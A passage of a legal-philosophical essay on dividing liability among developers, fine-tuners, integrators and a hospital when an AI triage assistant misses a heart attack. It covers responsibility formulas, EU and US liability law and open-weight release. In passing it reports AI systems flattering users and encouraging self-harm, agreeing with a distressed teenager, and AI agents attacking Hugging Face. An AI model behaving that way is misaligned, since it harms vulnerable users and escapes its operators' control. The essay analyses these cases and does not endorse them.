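The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a better test, known as NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". B's and C's failures together were enough to cause the injury, but C's alone was not, so B's failure is a cause. D's failure is a cause for the same reason. This seems right, but as Ferey and Dehez point out, the test gives little indication of how much each party contributed.

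### Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) gives each party a degree of responsibility for an outcome instead of a yes or no. The degree is 0 for a party that is not a cause and 1/(k+1) for a party that is, where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party.

The main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the winner's voters could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6.

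In the chest-pain case, C's degree of responsibility is 1 because the outcome already depends on C. The outcome doesn't depend on B, but it would if we changed one fact and put D's nurse at her desk, so k is 1 and B's degree is 1/2. D's degree is also 1/2, because its review would have mattered if the model had marked the conversation.

People seem to judge responsibility somewhat as Chockler and Halpern's measure does. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups of people counted triangles. The measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility better than a simple but-for model did. But the three degrees of responsibility in the chest-pain case add up to 2, so a court could not use them directly as shares.

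### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a method in 1953 that does produce shares. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains that it was originally a way to divide a gain among the people who had produced it together. To divide a harm, the method adds the parties' faults one at a time and assigns the whole harm to the party whose fault, combined with those already added, is enough to cause it. A party's Shapley share is the average amount assigned to it over every possible order.

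Three parties can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | Party that completes the harm |
|---|---|
| B, C, D | C |
| B, D, C | C |
| D, B, C | C |
| D, C, B | C |
| C, B, D | B |
| C, D, B | D |

C completes the harm in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. B and D each complete it in one order, so each has a share of 1/6. These orders are only a device for averaging and are unrelated to the order of events that night.

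With many parties, it is quicker to work with groups than with orders. If v(S) is the harm that a group S would cause without the others, party i's share is

Σ [(s − 1)!(n − s)!/n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)],

where the sum covers every group S that includes i, s is the group's size and n is the number of parties. Here each pair has a weight of 1/6 and the full group of three has a weight of 1/3. C makes the difference in two pairs and in the full group, which gives 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3. B makes the difference only in its pair with C.

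Ferey and Dehez get the same shares in an example where three firms poison a salmon pond. The first firm pours in 50 units of a chemical, the other two pour in 30 each, and anything above 75 units kills the fish. Like C, the first firm belongs to every combination that is enough to cause the harm.

Proponents defend the Shapley value as the only rule with four properties. The shares add up to the whole harm. A party that never makes a difference to the harm bears no share, and parties in identical positions bear equal shares. If there are two separate harms, dividing them separately gives each party the same total as dividing them together. A court would probably want at least the first three properties.

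C's degree of responsibility is twice B's, but its Shapley share is four times B's. Chockler and Halpern's measure depends only on the nearest situation in which a party would have been decisive. The Shapley value also depends on how many such situations there are, and C has more of them because B and D can substitute for each other but nobody can substitute for C. In the election example, a candidate's only voter in a 1–0 win has a degree of responsibility of 1, as does each winning voter in a 100–99 win. If we keep the 99 opposing votes fixed, the Shapley value gives the lone voter all the credit and each of the hundred voters 1/100.

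### Why neither number measures fault

Suppose B had a doctor check its medical text but still missed one unusual phrase, while D sent the night nurse home to save money. B and D would still have equal degrees and equal Shapley shares, because both calculations depend on which failures were enough to cause the injury, not on how careless each failure was. C ranks highest because of where its filter was in the design, and would even if it had tested the filter for a year.

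Chockler and Halpern acknowledge this and suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. They also imagine one person dumping 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumping 100, when the porch can hold only 999. Many of us would blame the first person more, but the Shapley value divides responsibility equally because the porch would not have collapsed without both loads.

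Timing can also make responsibility differ from fault. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. Billy's degree of responsibility is 0, though he threw just as accurately and with the same intent. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) questions this kind of result by replacing the children with two assassins who shoot the same person, neither knowing about the other. Chockler and Halpern expect that a court would probably hold Billy partly responsible.

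The shares also depend on how we count the parties. Suppose a contractor wrote C's filter, C was supposed to check it, and either of them could have prevented the failure. With four parties, the Shapley shares become 5/12 each for C and the contractor, and 1/12 each for B and D. B's and D's shares are half what they were before, even though neither did anything differently.

The calculation leaves out A because nobody knows whether B's model would have marked the conversation if A had trained the original differently, and Shapley's formula can't determine that. If Wang and colleagues are right that a modified model can't be cleanly divided, it may be better to treat its error as a single event and let a court decide how A and B share responsibility for it.

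### Belief and cost

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, come closer to fault by considering what a party believed before it acted and what it would have cost to act differently. They compare what the party did with each alternative. The difference in risk, δ, is how much likelier the party thought the harm was under its actual choice. They then reduce this number to allow for the cost of the alternative:

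blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost)/N

N is a number larger than the cost of any option, and a larger N makes cost a weaker excuse. If the party had several alternatives, its blameworthiness is the highest result among them. Cost matters because someone who could save a stranger only by dying has a δ of 1, yet we don't normally blame them for staying alive.

Suppose, using invented figures, that C believed better tests of its filter would cost €20,000 and reduce the chance of a serious injury from 6% to 1%, and D believed proper night reviews would cost €60,000 and reduce it by the same amount. For both, δ is 0.05.

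| | N = €100,000 | N = €1 million |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 | 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049 |
| D | 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 | 0.05 × 0.94 = 0.047 |

With the smaller N, C is twice as blameworthy as D, for much the same reason that C was the least-cost avoider in the earlier example. With the larger N, the two are almost equal. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of N is somewhat subjective, so two people can use the formula to find where they disagree about an excuse, but not to settle who is right.

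As with foreseeability, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let us score a party on the beliefs it should have had, so C can't lower its score by never testing the filter. Their examples are a drunk driver who feels able to drive and a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings.

Groups are a harder problem. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes a lake with 100 fishermen, where the fish will die out if at least ten people overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects the others to overfish, so he thinks that holding back would change nothing. The formula gives each of them a blame score close to zero, although together they killed off the fish. B and D could make the same excuse if B knew that D's nurse was never there and D knew that B's model hardly ever marked anything.

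Friedenberg and Halpern judge the group first. They ask how far the parties could have reduced the risk by coordinating and how much effort that would have taken, then divide the group's blame with the Shapley value. In the chest-pain case, coordinating would have taken little effort, because one test message sent at night would have revealed both faults. B and D may never have heard of each other, but C dealt with both and could easily have sent it.

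Friedenberg and Halpern also report an objection by the philosopher Cooper, who compared some collective blame to the taste of a stew. The taste comes from how the ingredients combine, so no ingredient is responsible for a particular fraction of it. Blame for harm caused by a fine-tuned model may well work the same way. Even so, the patient needs compensation, and a court can divide the amount owed among the parties without believing that blame comes in fractions.

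### When one party cannot pay

American legal guidance recommends dividing damages by causation first and then by responsibility. In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), Ferey and Dehez show that a weighted Shapley value matches these two steps when injuries follow one another. In practice, a judge or jury still has to choose the weights.

Suppose the patient's loss is €1 million and a court assigns 10% of the responsibility to A, 20% to B, 40% to C and 30% to D, but B's volunteers have no money.

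If each party owes only its own share, which lawyers call several or proportionate liability, A pays €100,000, C €400,000 and D €300,000. The patient receives €800,000 and bears the rest of the loss.

Under joint and several liability, the patient can demand the whole €1 million from A, C or D. If the patient chooses D, D can recover money from the others through a right of contribution. If A, C and D split B's €200,000 in proportion to their own shares (10:40:30), A takes on another €25,000, C €100,000 and D €75,000. A then pays €125,000 in total, C €500,000 and D €375,000.

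Under the German Civil Code (LawEuro, *Division 7. More than one obligor and obligee*), joint debtors owe equal parts unless something else determines their shares, and if one can't pay, the others cover its part. An equal split would cost A about €333,000, far more than its 10%.

Some legal systems compromise between the two basic rules. The American Law Institute, which publishes summaries of US law, sets out five alternatives for cases where several parties cause one indivisible harm. Two are the basic rules. Of the other three, one reallocates an unpaid share, one makes only parties above a certain percentage liable for the whole, and one depends on the type of loss. The last two rows below assume a threshold of 25% and a loss of €600,000 in medical costs and lost earnings plus €400,000 for pain.

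| Rule | A pays | C pays | D pays | Patient bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own share only | €100,000 | €400,000 | €300,000 | €200,000 |
| Joint and several | €125,000 | €500,000 | €375,000 | €0 |
| Joint and several above 25% | €100,000 | €514,000 | €386,000 | €0 |
| Joint and several, except for pain | €115,000 | €460,000 | €345,000 | €80,000 |

The case for joint and several liability is that the patient did nothing wrong and had no say in who supplied the hospital. Each of the others was at fault, and at least C and D could have looked into their suppliers or bought insurance. It seems worse for the patient to lose €200,000 because B is poor than for three responsible organisations to share that loss.

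The argument against this rule is that a party may have to pay for much more harm than it caused. If C also went bankrupt, A would owe €250,000 despite being only 10% responsible, and if D did too, A would owe the full €1 million. Testimony to the Pennsylvania General Assembly included the complaint that a defendant who was 1% at fault could have to pay 100% of an award. Claimants also have a reason to look for a rich defendant with a slight connection to the injury, such as A.

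Mondaq's *Between a rock and a hard place*, an article about a New Zealand Law Commission consultation, treats the choice of liability rule as a question of who should bear the risk of absent or bankrupt defendants, and finds some unfairness in either rule. The Commission's later report, *Liability of Multiple Defendants* (2014), calls the issue controversial and recommends keeping joint and several liability with some modifications. The government accepted its main recommendation. The EU's Product Liability Directive also makes businesses jointly and severally liable when they are liable for the same damage.

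Economic analysis doesn't clearly favour either rule. Buddle Findlay's *Legal update joint and several liability* reports that the Law Commission cited an analysis which found that the two rules create similar incentives to take care. But *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* finds that the NESS test and the Shapley value give injurers the best incentives, essentially because the victim receives full compensation. This is a reason to worry about a rule that leaves €200,000 unpaid.

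The patient might also be partly at fault. Harry Zavos, writing about California law, argued that in such cases the remaining parties, including the injured person, should split a bankrupt party's share in proportion to their fault. If the patient had ignored a clear warning and was 10% at fault, this would be fairer than charging the whole shortfall to the remaining defendants. A patient who did nothing wrong would still bear none of it.

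For an innocent patient, joint and several liability with some protection for minor contributors seems the best of these rules. A threshold gives A that protection, but it also gives every defendant a reason to fight over a few percentage points. Another option is to charge B's share to whoever chose B. American lawyers call the shares of bankrupt or defunct polluters "orphan shares", and Kilbert (2011), in *Neither Joint Nor Several*, describes the question of who should pay them as one of the most controversial in pollution clean-up cases. B's share was likely from the start to become an orphan share, because a volunteer project seldom has €200,000. C knew this when it built a commercial product on B's model, while A had no say in that choice. If C alone covered B's share, it would pay €600,000, and A and D would pay only their own shares.

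### Indemnity clauses and insurance

The parties can change who finally pays by agreeing to an indemnity clause, in which one party promises to cover another's losses from certain claims. If C had promised to indemnify D for any injury the assistant caused, D could recover its €375,000 from C, which would then pay €875,000 in total. If the clause limited the indemnity to €250,000, D would still pay €125,000.

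The patient never signed that contract, so they can still sue D for the full amount. The indemnity also works only if C can pay it. If B and C were both bankrupt, D's share would rise to €750,000 and its indemnity would be worthless.

Indemnities can also put the cost on a party that had little control over the risk. A large supplier may refuse to sell unless its customers indemnify it, even for faults that only the supplier could have found. D should therefore ask whether C could prevent the losses it is promising to cover. If C could not, the clause will do little to make the assistant safer.

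Insurance deals more directly with the risk that somebody can't pay. If B had a policy that covered its €200,000, the patient would receive the full €1 million under either basic rule, and nobody else would pay more than their own share. Volunteers are unlikely to buy such a policy, but C could pay the premium as part of the cost of using a free model.

An insured company has less to lose from its mistakes, so it may become less careful. Insurers try to prevent this by leaving part of each loss with the customer, charging more after a claim, or insisting on tests before they offer cover. Policies also have limits and exclusions. D should read C's policy as well as the indemnity clause, because a policy that excludes medical advice or errors by AI systems could leave C unable to pay D what it promised.

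## Whom courts and legislatures hold liable

A court divides a loss only among parties that are liable for it, so the injured patient must first show that someone is liable. Lawyers have three main theories for showing this, which lead to different defendants because they rest on different criteria.

### Three ways to bring a claim

In a negligence claim, the patient must prove that a defendant owed them a duty of care, acted carelessly and thereby caused the injury. Negligence depends on knowledge and control, since nobody can be careless about a risk they could neither foresee nor reduce. It is hard to prove against a software company because the evidence is usually in the company's own files. To show that C tested too little, the patient needs C's test records and an expert who can say how much testing would have been enough.

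Under strict product liability, if the patient proves that a defect in the product caused the injury, the maker must pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. This theory draws on cause and benefit, because the maker created the risk and earns money from it. It also fits Calabresi's test, because a maker can usually judge better than a customer which precautions are worth their cost.

A party can also be liable for the wrongs of people who act on its behalf. If one of D's nurses carelessly tells a patient to wait, D is liable even if it chose and supervised her well. The patient must prove that the nurse did something wrong in the course of her work. D's liability rests mainly on its accepted role, though D also directs the work and gains from it. Nobody disputes this rule for nurses, but it is much less clear that courts should treat software the same way.

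| Theory | Main criteria | What the patient must prove | Likeliest defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Knowledge and control | A duty of care, careless conduct, and injury as a result | C for poor testing, or D for leaving conversations unread |
| Strict product liability | Cause and benefit | A defect, and injury as a result | C |
| Liability for an agent | Accepted role | A wrong by someone doing the defendant's work, and injury as a result | D, if the assistant counts as an agent |

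Lab A is hard to hold liable on any of these grounds. It had no obvious duty to the patient, did not make the assistant and had nobody acting for it at the hospital. The patient's best chance against A would be to argue that A's model was a defective component of C's product.

### Software as a product

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), also known as the Product Liability Directive or Directive 2024/2853, treats software as a product from 9 December 2026. This includes AI systems, whether they run on the patient's phone or on C's servers. European lawyers had long disputed whether software was a product.

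Information is not a product, however, which could matter a good deal to a company whose software gives advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the previous directive, that bad health advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. C might argue that the advice "this can wait until morning" is also just information.

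The argument should probably fail, because C sold software to assess how urgent a patient's symptoms were, and the software did that badly, whereas a newspaper does not assess anyone's symptoms. But the line between the two is not entirely clear, and judges will have to draw it.

### Who counts as the manufacturer

Under the Directive, a manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else develop it, or presents themselves as its maker by putting their name on it. C clearly fits this definition. If C were based outside the EU, the patient could also claim against the assistant's importer or C's representative in the EU. A distributor is liable only if no one higher up the supply chain can be found in the EU and the distributor fails to name its supplier within a month of the patient's request.

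D becomes a manufacturer if it renames the assistant "Hospital D Symptom Guide" and appears to be its maker, or if it substantially modifies the assistant without C's consent and then puts it into service. Using the assistant does not by itself make D a manufacturer. C and D can agree on who ultimately pays, but no contract can limit what either owes the patient under the Directive.

C is also liable for defective components that it built into the assistant, so the patient does not have to find out whether the error began in A's training data, B's medical text or C's instructions. This rule is useful because it may be impossible to cleanly separate the contributions to a modified model.

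The patient may also claim against the component's maker. B's volunteers are probably safe because the Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. A is more exposed if its release had a commercial purpose, even though it charged nothing. But A would escape liability if it proved that the fault lay in the design of C's assistant. That defence suits a general-purpose model fairly well, because the model does not become defective just because somebody builds a medical product on it without testing.

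A small software firm can also ask the company that integrates its software to give up any right to recover money from it later. If B were a small business, C might agree to this and end up bearing the whole cost of B's mistakes, but the patient could still sue either of them.

### What makes an assistant defective

Strict liability still requires a defect. Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the maker presented the product, how people can reasonably be expected to use it, and the needs of the people it was meant for. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent harm, its failure to do so also counts. The Directive gives the example of a smoke alarm, and an assistant that is supposed to recognise emergencies is much like one.

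Warnings do not excuse an otherwise unsafe product. Even if C told patients on every screen that the assistant makes mistakes, the court would still ask how safe the public was entitled to expect it to be. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as lapses of concentration and the predictable behaviour of children.

None of this determines how many mistakes a medical assistant may make. Suppose C's assistant misses one heart attack in a thousand and experienced triage nurses miss three. A court could hold that the public is entitled to expect no more than good human care, so the assistant is not defective and the patient receives no compensation. It could also hold that the assistant is defective because it failed at its only function when it told someone with an obvious heart attack to wait. The Directive allows either ruling. Error rates, which Matthias set aside, will probably be important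 in the argument.

Under the Directive, a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. This rule contradicts Matthias's conclusion about learning machines, at least for compensation, but it does not address whether anyone deserves blame.

A manufacturer has a defence if it can prove that no one could have discovered the defect using the most advanced accessible knowledge. Its own failure to discover the defect isn't enough. C would have difficulty proving this, even if the patient used a phrase no tester had thought of, because anyone could have typed the phrase and read the answer.

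### Control after release

A kettle's maker can usually avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the kettle left the factory. The Directive removes this defence where the defect comes from software that the manufacturer still controls, and a manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. If C changes the assistant's instructions in March and this makes the assistant worse at recognising heart attacks, C is liable for the change, even though the assistant was safe when D bought it.

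C may also be liable for failing to provide an update that the assistant needed to stay safe. According to the Directive's introductory text, there is still no obligation to supply updates, so C can stop maintaining the assistant but may have to pay for any resulting harm. When C does correct a fault, the better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective, so C has less reason to fear that a repair will count as an admission.

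This is a sensible answer to one weakness of the control criterion, that a company can claim its control ended at the sale. It is less effective against a company that really gives control away, as A did by publishing its weights. A may therefore be able to use the defence about later defects, but not for a fault its model already had on release.

### How the patient proves the case

The patient has a copy of the conversation and a cardiologist's report. Under the Directive, that person must still prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, but national courts have to make this easier:

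1. If the claim is plausible, the court can order C to disclose relevant evidence. C may have to organise it so that other people can understand it, and the court can protect C's trade secrets while the case goes on.
2. If C refuses, the court presumes that the assistant was defective. It does the same if the patient shows an obvious malfunction, or a breach of mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm.
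3. Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the two typically go together.
4. If the case is still excessively difficult because of its technical complexity, the patient has only to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Nobody expects the patient to explain how the model works.

C can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It may not be able to explain the model either, so its best evidence would be thorough test results and records of what the assistant told other patients, which gives companies a reason to keep both. But a court could presume too much and make C pay for a heart attack that would have done the same damage even if the patient had left for the hospital immediately. Medical evidence could be more useful than evidence about the model for deciding whether the delay worsened the damage.

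The rule about mandatory safety requirements will become more useful once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, in December 2027 at the earliest. Breaches of those rules are an obvious way to trigger the presumption.

### Losses the Directive leaves out

The patient can recover medical costs and lost earnings, and money for pain where national law allows it. The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. National law cannot cap what the manufacturer owes. The patient has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and generally no more than ten years from the product's release. The ten-year limit extends to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

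That list omits many of the harms people associate with AI. A job applicant rejected by a biased system has no claim under the Directive, nor does someone whose private messages an assistant reveals. Financial loss alone does not support a claim either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan Chase's warning in October that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear the resulting losses. Only human beings can claim, so the Directive would not have helped Hugging Face after OpenAI's agents attacked it.

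Other laws may allow claims for all of these losses. The Directive also leaves the patient free to sue D for negligence or breach of contract. But the Directive's strict liability rule and its help with proof do not apply to those claims.

### Late national laws

An EU directive takes effect mainly through national legislation, and many states were late. The law firm Reed Smith's late-summer survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished their legislation. Twelve other states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

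Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed a law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small software businesses (Januschewsky, 2026). This brings the group to at least four states. The Dutch and Slovak bills were well advanced in the summer. Austria's government had published a draft but had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, five days before the deadline.

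In a state that is late to transpose the directive, courts generally can't apply it directly against a private company. They must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but if the existing law is clear, it may prevent them from giving the directive full effect. The new rules also cover only products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. If C launched its assistant earlier, the old rules would apply until C modified it substantially. As with the AI Act, a company could gain by launching early and then changing the product as little as possible.

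States may adopt stricter or weaker rules than the Directive's only where it allows them to. For example, they may decide whether manufacturers can defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to deny manufacturers this defence, while Germany keeps it for nearly all products. Finnish and Swedish drafts also seem to make it easier for claimants to show excessive difficulty in proving their case, but it is less clear that the Directive permits this.

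### The argument over new European rules

In 2022, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to complement the Product Liability Directive by covering negligence claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had led to an AI system's harmful output. This would have helped the patient in a claim against D, which is not the assistant's manufacturer. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

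*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament argued on 22 October 2026 over reviving such rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people call it "cheap, dangerous junk", not innovative, and the manufacturer pays. She wants an act that also covers the development and testing of AI.

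Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the amended AI Act, replied that the Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had made a similar point in Dublin the week before, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). But not everyone on the centre-right agrees. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, told Jahangir that Axel Voss, another centre-right member, was among those pointing to gaps in the law.

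The phone charger is a weak example for van Sparrentak's case, because the new Product Liability Directive would already make the manufacturer pay if an AI product burned down a house. The remaining gaps include financial losses, harm to businesses, claims against deployers, and experiments with unreleased models. Her demand for rules on testing directly addresses the last gap, which the attack on Hugging Face shows is a real problem.

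Kokalari's reply also has a gap, because the AI Act allows authorities to fine companies but gives injured people no right to compensation. Even if well enforced, it cannot replace a liability law. A better argument for waiting is that no court has yet issued a judgment under the Product Liability Directive, and legislators will know more about what is missing in a few years. But anyone injured in the meantime would have to rely on national negligence law, with its problems of proof.

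Stanciuc notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

### Google's summaries and Air Canada's chatbot

Courts are already deciding liability without waiting for legislators. In June 2026 a court in Munich held Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's AI writes above its search results. In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) reports that Google argued that users can check the summaries themselves and generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this defence and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

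That reasoning depends on whose statement it was, not on how carefully Google built the system. Unlike an ordinary search result, which passes on what another website has written, a summary contains new sentences that Google chose to write and display.

The defence that users can check is somewhat persuasive when the person who might be harmed is the reader and the original web pages are one click away, but it doesn't work when that person is the subject of the summary. Schneier mentions Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler who is suing Google in Ontario because its AI summary falsely identified him as a sex offender. MacIsaac could not protect himself by checking the sources, because the danger was that other people wouldn't check them. The patient with chest pain is in a different position, but also could not check without going to the hospital.

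If the ruling survives, Google could face serious consequences. Schneier cites tests in which about 10% of the summaries contained mistakes, and calculates that 5 trillion searches a year would produce 16,000 faulty summaries every second. Not every search produces a summary, so the real number should be lower, and most mistakes are harmless.

Schneier mainly argues that an AI agent acts for whoever deploys it, and that the law should treat it that way. A company is bound by contracts that its human agents sign in its name, and a doctor who gives dangerously wrong advice is liable for malpractice. If companies could avoid these obligations by using software, they would have a reason to replace people with AI even where the AI was worse. Schneier cites a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada refused to honor a discount its chatbot had promised a customer. The airline argued that the chatbot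 was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but it lost the case.

This argument about incentives is persuasive, because D should not be able to save a nurse's salary and also avoid liability for mistakes in the work the nurse would have done. But an employer's liability for an employee generally depends on the employee having done something wrong, and a careful doctor who misses an unusual heart attack has not committed malpractice. Software can't be careful or careless, which complicates the comparison with human agents, and a court would need another way to decide which of its mistakes create liability. It might ask whether a competent nurse would have given the same answer, a test that doesn't require looking inside the model. The Air Canada case did not settle this question, because the tribunal decided it as negligence, finding that the airline had not taken reasonable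 care to make sure its chatbot was accurate.

Treating AI as an agent also places the cost on deployers, some of whom can do very little to avoid it. A village clinic that uses C's assistant can't test it as C can, and is poorly placed to negotiate an indemnity. If the same fault affects forty clinics, bringing a separate claim against each is an indirect way to get C to repair one product. The agency rule is still good for the patient, who knows the clinic and may never have heard of C. It works best if the clinic can then recover the money from the company that could have prevented the error.

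### A developer's duty and a user's misuse

American courts are considering what a developer owes the people who talk to its product. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app lets people converse with invented characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used it heavily. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

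The distinction resembles the European one between software and information, and it could be just as hard to apply. A missing age check is clearly part of an app's design. A tendency to agree with a distressed teenager is harder to classify, because it appears only in what the app says but may result from how the developer trained the model.

OpenAI argued in a November 2025 filing in a similar dispute, a California case about the death of a 16-year-old who used ChatGPT, that his misuse of the product had caused or contributed to the harm. Misuse is a reasonable defence when a customer does something bizarre. It is weaker when the developer knows that many people use the product in that way, and weaker still when those users are children. Under the EU's rules, a court would ask whether the behaviour was foreseeable, and a clause in the terms of service would not settle that question.

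### American statutes and bills

The United States has no federal equivalent of the Product Liability Directive for AI. State law mostly governs liability, and proposals in Congress take opposite approaches.

| Law or proposal | Who carries the burden | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316, in force since January 2026 | Developers, modifiers and users of AI | They can't defend themselves by saying that the AI acted autonomously |
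| Colorado's AI law, as enacted in 2024 | Developers and deployers | Both must take reasonable care to prevent discrimination |
| AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025 | Mainly developers | People could sue under federal law over defective AI products |
| RISE Act, a Senate bill from 2025 | Professionals who use AI | Developers would be immune if they disclosed enough about their product |
| Senators' proposals of autumn 2026 | Makers and users of advanced models | Civil and criminal liability for misuse |

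AB 316 removes one defence but creates no new claim. In the invented case, C could not defend itself in a Californian court by arguing that the assistant had made its own decision. C could still argue that it had been careful, that the injury was unforeseeable or that somebody else was more at fault. The patient would have to prove negligence or a defect, as before.

Colorado's original law covered discrimination in important decisions, and only the state's attorney general could enforce it, so it would not have given the patient a claim over a missed heart attack. Legislators postponed it in 2025, before it took effect.

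The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, is the closest to the European approach. Developers would be liable for defective designs and inadequate warnings. A deployer would take on a developer's liability if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Under such a rule, C might be both a developer and a deployer, since it built the assistant but not the model, and this would leave much room for dispute.

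Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act uses knowledge as the criterion instead. A developer would be immune from liability for its product's errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used the product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish documents describing how the system works, what it is for and where it fails. Reckless developers would lose the protection.

This is partly justified, because a doctor who has read about an assistant's weaknesses can decide when to ignore it, and the developer isn't there to make that decision. But disclosure helps only with weaknesses that the developer knows about, and a busy doctor may not be able to spot an error even after reading everything disclosed. The immunity also would not apply to the chest-pain case, because no professional stood between the assistant and the patient. If D hired a night doctor to approve the assistant's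 answers, the developer might become immune, and the doctor could well become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

The AI LEAD and RISE bills will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless it enacts them first. The newer proposals respond to attacks by AI agents. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. The senators argue that companies would then have more reason to prevent such attacks. The threat of prison might make people more careful, but criminal law usually requires proof of what a particular person knew, which is hard to find in a large company.

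### Where the rules agree

Courts and legislatures agree most clearly that an AI system cannot itself be held liable. Air Canada lost after arguing that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, California has barred defendants from making that kind of argument, and the Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for unexpected behaviour. Few of these rules were written with the philosophers' responsibility gap in mind, but courts and legislators seem unwilling to let such a gap leave an injured person with no one to sue.

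There is also fairly wide agreement that someone who changes a product, or presents it as their own, should take on some of its maker's liability. C has done both with B's model, so C would be the natural first defendant under the Directive and probably under the AI LEAD Act.

The rules differ most on how much a warning protects a developer. Disclosure could end the developer's liability under the RISE Act, whereas under the Directive a warning is only one fact to consider, and the product may still be defective. Lab A published general test results but none for medicine, so its liability depends heavily on which approach a court follows and on whether A was in the business of supplying a product.

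## Open-weight models: who answers after release

Lab A published its weights for anyone to download, so it can no longer do much about what happens to them. People disagree about whether this also ends its responsibility.

### What a developer can still do

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the old one. Later that year OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than three million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could not have recalled the downloaded copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses the two cases to show how much control a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights.

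A can still publish a corrected model, put a warning on its download page, take the page down and write to any users it knows about. It cannot recall copies, see what people ask the model or make anyone install the correction. A could have supplied a filter to check the model's answers, but anyone who runs the model can switch the filter off.

Safety training is part of the weights, so it is harder to remove, but fine-tuning can damage it by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that even harmless, commonly used training data can do this. (Some of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.) If A had trained its model to tell people with chest pain to go to hospital, fine-tuning it on B's medical text could have weakened that behaviour without anyone at A or B noticing.

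### Open weights and open source

People often call a model "open source" when only its weights are public. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source software licences, published a stricter definition in 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and that the developer supply the code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build an equivalent system. Many well-known models do not meet this definition, and *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) describes the boundary between open-source and open-weight AI as unsettled.

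*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) lists 17 components that a developer can release. It sorts releases into three classes, from least to most complete, and each class includes everything in the one before it.

| Class | Main additions | What C could check in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| III. Open Model | Final weights, model design, test results and descriptions of the model and data | How the model behaves |
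| II. Open Tooling | Code for training, running and testing the model, and the test data | Whether A's published test results are right |
| I. Open Science | Training data, the code that prepared it, weights from earlier stages and a research paper | Whether A's data contained bad advice about chest pain |

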